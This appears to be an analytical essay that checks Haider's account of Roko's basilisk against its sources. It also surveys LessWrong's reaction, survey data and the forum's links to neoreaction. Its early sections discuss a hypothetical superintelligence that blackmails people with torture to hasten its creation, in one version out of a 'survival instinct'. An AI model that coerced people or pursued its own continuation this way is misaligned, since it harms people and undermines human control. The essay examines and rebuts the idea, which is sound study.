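Roko's original version has a further problem, because its AI is supposed to do what humanity would want on reflection, and most people object to torture and blackmail. Yudkowsky said there was about zero chance that a Friendly AI would torture people who hadn't helped it, and that he would build a different AI if he expected a design to do so. Roko had assumed that humanity's considered wishes would be utilitarian enough to permit such torture, but CEV doesn't guarantee that.

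Yudkowsky also noted in the original discussion that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI that punishes people for helping the basilisk as one that punishes them for failing to help it. Nobody has good grounds to fear one more than the other. Critics have long made the same reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should devote themselves to God because the possible reward and punishment are so great. Roko made this comparison in 2020 and agreed that the reply defeats the basilisk argument.

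A more recent LessWrong post argues that the basilisk may work on humans after all. Its author drops CEV and imagines an AI with some other goal that it can pursue only if it exists. On this view, a person needs to understand only the reasoning that would lead the AI to punish people, which may be quite simple, rather than the whole superintelligence. The author adds that some people remain frightened despite the counterarguments, and that some of them will probably act on their fear. This could make the threat worthwhile, as any chance of compliance above one in eleven does in the example.

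The author had earlier asked other members for counterarguments, and the post discusses their replies. Tailcalled argued that an AI might learn to make acausal deals but would care only about those that start after it decides to make them, which would exclude deals with people in its past. Interstice argued that many possible AIs would compete to influence the same humans. Each would have a reason to punish people who obeyed a rival, so nobody could make an informed choice of which to obey. The author doubts this, because machines that can make acausal threats should also be able to make acausal agreements with one another.

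The case for a simple model of the AI is weak. A person may understand an argument for punishing people without knowing that a real machine would act on it, and the author allows that a machine might consider the argument and discard it. The post also treats the lack of agreement on any single refutation as a sign that the question is still open, but people who prefer different refutations can still be right that the threat fails, because several of the objections could each be sufficient.

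### What Haider changed

In Viewpoint Magazine, Haider tells readers that he is simplifying Roko's post. He gets the post's date and the opening insult of Yudkowsky's reply right. He also quotes the reply's closing parenthetical accurately but omits its last sentence, in which Yudkowsky urges extreme caution.

Haider's largest change is to the AI's motive. In his version, the machine develops a "survival instinct" and punishes people to hasten its own creation. Roko's AI would also want to exist sooner, but to save lives. Haider's version is closer to the one in the recent LessWrong post, which describes that kind of basilisk as the most common on the forum. He may therefore have been repeating a popular retelling.

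Giving the AI a survival instinct weakens Haider's essay. He wants to show that machines take on their makers' values, and Roko's post is a much better example of this than Deep Dream's dogs. Roko's AI tortures people because it applies a moral theory that was popular among those who hoped to build it. With a survival instinct, it becomes an ordinary science-fiction villain, and its makers' ethics hardly matter.

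Haider also makes the demand and the punishment more extreme. Roko wrote about people who gave less than all their disposable income, while Haider says everyone who hears of the threat must devote their life to building the computer. Haider describes torture "for all eternity", but *Roko's basilisk* notes that the punishment in the post, though enormous, doesn't appear to be infinite.

Haider tells readers that the threat may seem silly if they don't understand "Bayesian decision theory". Under that theory, an agent weighs the possible results of each choice by their probability, which doesn't by itself give a future machine any reason to punish people for what they did in the past. Roko's argument depends on timeless decision theory, which Haider never mentions. Without it, his readers can't see why anyone took the threat seriously, or why a policy of ignoring it might work.

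The claim that Yudkowsky replied by "aggressively debunking Roko's mathematics" is wrong. The reply contains no calculations and doesn't point out a mathematical error by Roko. Yudkowsky does mention a formal proof, but it concerns his own advice, and he says it doesn't exist yet.

Haider then attributes to Yudkowsky the idea that the AI would find Roko's post in an archive and be inspired by it. Yudkowsky was worried about how people would reason before the AI existed. A superintelligence could presumably think of blackmail without Roko's post, but it would gain nothing unless its victims had predicted the threat and might respond to it. Haider's phrase "condemned by our awareness" is closer to Yudkowsky's view, though Yudkowsky thought that awareness alone did not condemn people and that they could refuse to respond. Haider leaves out his advice to refuse and tells readers that they are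 "forced to choose" between slave labour and torment.

The archive matters to Haider because it lets him present the basilisk as hyperstition, a fiction that helps make itself real. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't support this, because any danger would remain for people who had worked through the idea even if the post vanished from every archive.

Haider also writes that Roko named Elon Musk as someone who could make a worthy contribution to the AI and "will be duly rewarded". Haider is wrong about the reward, since *Roko's basilisk* states that the post did not suggest one. A donor could at most hope to escape punishment. The passage containing the threat is about donors in general and names nobody. The "billionaire" of Roko's title is any donor who wins the lottery in another branch.

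### The name

Haider says that the name "Roko's Basilisk" caught on in the discussion that followed the post, and that it refers to a mythical creature that kills anyone who glimpses it. But for some months LessWrong's members commonly called the post "the Forbidden Post". *Roko's basilisk* credits the name to a user called cousin_it in early 2011, and reports that it became a popular search term only in late 2012.

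Yudkowsky introduced his term "the Babyfucker" about two and a half years after Roko's post, or around the beginning of 2013, in a Reddit thread he had started for uncensored discussion. Haider gives no date for the term and makes it sound like part of the original quarrel. In the MetaFilter discussion *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (June 2014), a commenter made fun of Yudkowsky for inventing his own word instead of using everyone else's.

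The origin of the comparison with the *Necronomicon*, H.P. Lovecraft's fictional book of forbidden knowledge, is less certain. Haider attributes it to Yudkowsky, but within months of the post a RationalWiki editor had already mocked LessWrong by comparing the idea to Lovecraft's monster Cthulhu.

The name "basilisk" came to LessWrong from David Langford's 1988 science fiction story "BLIT", in which the "Basilisk" is an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. A user called jimrandomh commented on the original post that Roko's idea resembled it. The story's villains spray the image on walls, guided by a computer so that they don't have to look at it. Yudkowsky later used the story to explain his anger that Roko had posted on the public internet a thought that Roko himself believed could get people tortured for having it.

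## After July 2010: How LessWrong's members reacted, and their ties to neoreaction

In a 2017 article in Viewpoint Magazine, Haider writes that Roko's post caused "panic, outrage, and 'terrible nightmares'" among LessWrong's users, and he repeats Breitbart's statement that neoreaction grew out of their debates. Both claims had been made before, and members of the forum had already disputed them.

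### The "terrible nightmares"

Haider presents one person's fear as the reaction of a whole forum. The phrase "terrible nightmares" comes from Roko, who wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute (SIAI) "was severely worried by this, to the point of having terrible nightmares", and wished to remain anonymous. LessWrong's wiki preserves the sentence because Yudkowsky quoted it at the top of his angry reply. Roko's post can't have caused the nightmares, because they had already happened when he wrote it.

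The sentence does show that the idea frightened somebody. Roko included it to answer the objection that nobody could take such a threat seriously, and Yudkowsky gave the risk of "horrible nightmares" as one of his two reasons for banning the post. Years later, a LessWrong commenter remembered someone, possibly the same person, who had been "hideously upset", and described him as prone to anxiety and obsession.

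"Outrage" fairly describes Yudkowsky's reply, but he was outraged at Roko. The other members mostly rejected Roko's argument. Gwern, a LessWrong user quoted on the wiki, reported that "only a few" members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that outsiders seemed to know exactly whom it affected without knowing any such people. Sandifer, who named a book after the basilisk and had little reason to play it down, agreed in Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2016) that it "didn't actually freak out a huge number of people".

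### The deletion and the ban

Haider never mentions that Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and the discussion below it, and banned the topic from the site. The ban lasted up to five years. In his 2015 post *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Rob Bensinger told members that it had ended. It is hard to see how a dense post on a specialist forum would have become famous without the ban.

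In 2014, Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko because the post had surprised and shocked him. He considered the idea a potential information hazard, meaning knowledge that can harm those who learn it or others. He thought it was wrong to spread such an idea even if Roko's version didn't work.

Yudkowsky also thought that experts shouldn't explain in public why a dangerous idea fails, in case someone finds a way to repair it. This rule made the misunderstanding much harder to correct, because the easiest way to reassure people would have been to tell them what was wrong with the argument. He gave some of his objections in 2014, "with some reluctance", and kept others to himself.

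Bensinger thought the policy made little sense whether or not Roko's argument was dangerous. If somebody might have repaired the argument, Yudkowsky shouldn't have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko on a public thread. Otherwise, banning the topic for years was a poor way to teach people about information hazards.

Some commenters on Bensinger's post concluded that censorship doesn't work on the internet. Another, Houshalter, replied that people hear only about the censorship that fails. He said that moderators on Reddit delete comments without telling anyone, and that a program on its technology forum removed posts about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Many LessWrong members had already seen Roko's post, but a quiet deletion might still have worked there. Instead, Yudkowsky announced the ban in a comment full of capital letters.

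Another commenter suspected that Yudkowsky had wanted the publicity. Others answered that the site carried no advertising, that the attention did it no good, and that angry people make hasty decisions. Their explanation fits his own account and doesn't require him to have foreseen years of press coverage.

### How the story spread

A few months after the deletion, the RationalWiki editor who compared the idea to Cthulhu wrote that LessWrong was suppressing it to protect its members' sanity. The editor added, "Yes they really do believe that." The editor was guessing from Yudkowsky's behaviour, and the members couldn't correct the claim on their own forum. RationalWiki expanded the passage into a separate article, which remained the main source on the affair for several years.

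The article introduced the basilisk as an argument people used to win support, or even donations, for building a superintelligence. Bensinger objected that nobody had ever given an example of this. Business Insider and a site called Outer Places then presented the argument as a call to help the machines.

David Auerbach wrote the best-known version, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", for Slate in July 2014. He described LessWrong's members as "freaked out". He argued that the basilisk could threaten only people who had committed themselves to timeless decision theory and the other ideas behind it, and that some members had. Auerbach understood that Yudkowsky banned the topic because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he expected the machine to exist. He didn't say how many members believed in the threat. He also repeated a friend's joke that belief in it might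 be a "referendum on autism".

According to LessWrong's wiki, the only evidence these accounts had of widespread belief was the way the site's moderators behaved. A ban by one cautious man is weak evidence of what thousands of readers think. But outsiders had little else to go on, and Bensinger put much of the blame on LessWrong's own policies. Haider's "panic" is close to Slate's "freaked out", but he leaves out the ban, which was the main reason anyone had to believe there was a panic.

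### The 2016 survey

A 2016 survey of LessWrong's "diaspora", meaning its members and the readers who had drifted to related sites, included a section on the basilisk. Only about half of the 3,083 respondents answered most of these questions.

| Question | Number who answered | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Do you know what Roko's basilisk is? | 2,077 | Yes: 1,521 (73.2%) |
| Is Roko's argument correct? | 1,469 | Yes: 75 (5.1%)<br>Yes, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons: 339 (23.1%)<br>No: 1,055 (71.8%) |
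| Have you ever felt anxious about it? | 1,606 | Yes: 142 (8.8%)<br>Yes, but only because I worry about everything: 189 (11.8%)<br>No: 1,275 (79.4%) |
| Are you worrying about it now? | 1,611 | Yes: 29 (1.8%)<br>Yes, but only because I worry about everything: 60 (3.7%)<br>No: 1,522 (94.5%) |

Even the count of 75 believers may be too high. Eight of them had said earlier in the survey that they had heard of the basilisk but didn't know what it was, and a few per cent of people will agree with almost anything in a questionnaire.

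Most of the worry was brief. Of the 1,518 people who said how long they had worried, if at all, 714 had not worried, 711 had worried for between a few seconds and an hour, and 93 had worried for a day or more, including 13 who had worried for at least a month. The basilisk therefore caused a few people real distress, but "panic" is the wrong word for the group's reaction as a whole.

The answers also give some support to Yudkowsky's concern about information hazards. Of 1,509 people, 199 thought ideas like the basilisk could be dangerous for reasons of decision theory, while 253 thought the main danger was that such ideas made everyone involved look foolish. As for the joke in Slate, autistic respondents were more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk, but the link was much stronger for people with anxiety disorders, and strongest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

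The ban affected where people first read the argument. Roko's original post was the first source for 323 people, and RationalWiki, which was critical of LessWrong, was the first source for almost as many, 314.

People who believed the argument were about twice as likely as others to have given money to MIRI. This would be expected if the basilisk worked as a threat, but someone who already worries about AI is more likely both to fear the basilisk and to support MIRI, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. The believers gave $6,601 altogether, about 5% of the total, which is roughly their share of the respondents.

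People chose whether to take the survey, and anyone who had left the community in distress was unlikely to have done so. Some believers may also have kept quiet out of embarrassment, although only eight people skipped the basilisk questions and went on to answer the next one. A bigger problem is that the survey took place six years after the post. In *2014 Survey Results*, a report on an earlier questionnaire, at least half of those who said when they had joined the community gave 2011 or later. By 2016, only 13% of respondents read LessWrong regularly, while 64% regularly read Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. The 2016 survey is good evidence that the basilisk had no lasting hold on this community, but it can't show how members felt in July 2010.

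### Whether neoreaction began on LessWrong

Haider's own chronology contradicts the Breitbart article, since Yarvin's first manifesto is two years older than the forum. But the two circles had been in contact before LessWrong opened. According to Eruditorum Press, Yarvin commented on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's site, where Yudkowsky first blogged. Yarvin also wrote about Yudkowsky, and Sandifer thought Yarvin rejected him with the passion of a former believer. These contacts suggest that both men appealed to readers who enjoyed long, contrarian arguments, but not that Yarvin got his politics from Yudkowsky.

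LessWrong could still have helped the movement grow. According to the RationalWiki article *Neoreactionary movement*, the forum was for a long time "the only place you'd see these ideas" without stumbling on a neoreactionary blog. This is plausible for young programmers, who made up much of the forum's readership. But Yarvin also reached people in very different fields. The Point names Steve Bannon, the finance writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb and the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat among his readers.

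Members of LessWrong noticed that neoreactionaries used the forum's jargon. In a thread called *neo reactionaries why are you neo reactionary*, one member argued that LessWrong's ideas about knowledge had helped prepare the ground for neoreaction, so the shared jargon was more than a habit left over from the movement's early days. Another member preferred open discussion to silence, reasoning that if the two groups were going to sound alike anyway, outsiders should know LessWrong as a place where people discussed neoreactionary ideas "and sometimes criticized" them.

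People can adopt a way of arguing without adopting the political conclusions of others who use it, and most people who learned to talk about biases and probabilities on LessWrong never became monarchists. Haider's own summary, that "dispassionate rationality had led some users of the forum to dark places", is more cautious than the Breitbart line he quotes and much easier to defend.

### How many members were neoreactionaries

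Harper's reported that 40 of the 1,636 people who took LessWrong's 2013 survey, or 2.4%, called themselves reactionaries. The magazine described this group as a mixture of former libertarians, ethnonationalists, monarchists and others, so some may not have been followers of Yarvin. Haider took the "New Enlightenment" quotation from the same article but left out the survey figure, which would have shown his readers how large the group was.

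The proportion was similar in later years. In the 2014 survey, 29 of 1,503 respondents, or 1.9%, chose "neoreactionary" from a long list of political labels. In the 2016 results, a table of charitable donations by political affiliation listed 28 neoreactionaries among 1,515 people, or 1.8%, though it may leave out people who skipped the questions about money.

Social democrats, liberals and libertarians far outnumbered neoreactionaries, and together they made up over 90% of respondents in 2014, when people had to choose from a shorter list. But on the longer list, neoreactionaries slightly outnumbered ordinary conservatives, of whom there were 23. Sandifer reported that, according to many former members, a significant part of the community had been openly neoreactionary when the forum was busier, and a larger part had been willing to take such ideas seriously.

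The 2014 survey partly supports her. Respondents rated "human biodiversity" 2.93 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, and at least a quarter chose 4 or 5. Haider describes the phrase as the neoreactionaries' euphemism for their theory that races differ in cognitive ability. Some respondents may have understood it more innocently, and respondents on average rated immigration 4 and feminism 3.67. Even so, many more people on LessWrong sympathised with one of neoreaction's central ideas than belonged to the movement.

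### Anissimov and More Right

MIRI's former media director, Michael Anissimov, is the clearest personal link between the two groups, and his case is enough to show that a person could go from Yudkowsky's institute to the far right. He later wrote *A Critique of Democracy* and a self-described "white nationalist manifesto".

Haider writes that Anissimov left MIRI in 2013, "given the hostile work environment", and opened a competing forum called MoreRight. The remark about the work environment is a joke about Yudkowsky's declared hostility to neoreaction. Haider doesn't quote Anissimov or anyone at MIRI on why he left. Anissimov's colleagues may have objected to his politics, but the joke isn't evidence that they did.

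The name More Right was an obvious play on LessWrong. Haider calls it a forum, but Sandifer calls it a blog. A rival forum would be stronger evidence that a group of members had left LessWrong together, since a blog needs only a few writers. More Right had closed by the time Haider wrote about it.

As media director, Anissimov handled publicity, and nothing in the essay suggests that he shaped the institute's research or LessWrong's discussions. One former employee's politics are weak evidence about an organisation, especially when its founder publicly rejected them.

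### Peter Thiel's money

Haider mentions Peter Thiel throughout the essay, as an investor in Yarvin's company Urbit, a former backer of floating cities and the author of a 2009 essay that Land cites. He doesn't mention that Thiel also gave money to MIRI. Sandifer had pointed out this funding in 2016, when she called Thiel the "sugar daddy" that Yarvin and Yudkowsky had in common.

Harper's reports that Yudkowsky met Thiel at a dinner in 2005 and invited him to speak at the first Singularity Summit. Thiel later funded other projects in the same circle. He put $500,000 into MetaMed, a medical company that Michael Vassar founded after stepping down as president of the Singularity Institute, and he supported Leverage Research, a non-profit whose founder taught at a rationality workshop.

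This would have helped Haider's case more than the basilisk does. His essay is about who owns the machines and who pays for them, and Thiel, a billionaire who had written that freedom and democracy were incompatible, was paying for work on both sides. But Thiel could have had different reasons for each investment, and accepting his money didn't commit anyone to his politics. Harper's found a shared faith in corporate capitalism among Thiel, Vassar and Yudkowsky, but many people who don't want to abolish elections hold the same faith. At the workshop its reporter attended, almost everyone found politics upsetting, and conversations soon returned to philosophy and mathematics.

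### Disavowals and later contact

Haider treats Yudkowsky fairly on this question, quoting his disavowal of neoreaction right after the Breitbart line. Even RationalWiki, which seldom gives Yudkowsky the benefit of the doubt, agrees that he explicitly repudiated the movement and pointed people to Alexander's long rebuttal, the "Anti-Reactionary FAQ". The same article says the neoreactionaries took offence and left, many of them for the comments on Alexander's blog.

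Sandifer, too, said that Yudkowsky "is not a neoreactionary" and that he was actively hostile to the movement's worst beliefs. She was answering people who had accused her book, *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, of smearing him by association. She thought he was an entertaining crackpot, and said she had put him in the book because she needed someone who wasn't evil. She also maintained that the rationalists and the neoreactionaries overlapped "somewhat heavily", which is consistent with her view of Yudkowsky, since he didn't control who read him.

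One of her examples is nydwracu, a blogger active in both circles who had complained about the book. He replied in the comments that the connection between Yudkowsky and neoreaction was a false narrative. He added that people on the alt-right kept getting angry with him for associating with rationalists, and that about two thirds of the rationalists had blocked him. If he was right, the two groups were in regular contact, but many people on both sides disliked it.

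Sandifer also identifies a direct link between Land and the basilisk. Land called Yudkowsky's reply to Roko "one of the most gloriously gone texts of modern times". Land's novella *Phyl-Undhu* draws on the basilisk and includes a character called Alex Scott, who explains one of Scott Alexander's theories. Haider misses this link and compares the basilisk with an essay Land wrote in the 1990s, though he could have used Land's own response to the basilisk.

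Alexander later wrote about neoreaction's decline in Astral Codex Ten's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*. In his view, the alt-right won. It was ironic and populist and spread through short posts, while neoreaction was "dead serious" and relied on 10,000-word essays full of statistics. Some neoreactionaries joined the alt-right in time to keep a little influence, but the two movements were too different to merge. He finds Yarvin's more recent writing interesting but "not exactly neoreaction".

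This counts against Breitbart's picture of neoreactionaries as the intellectual leaders of the alt-right, but Alexander overstates the contrast. Haider describes Yarvin's whole style as trolling, and Land admired the "vast structures of historical irony" in Yarvin's work. Alexander's own readers also enjoyed long essays full of statistics, which helps explain why so many neoreactionaries ended up in his comments.
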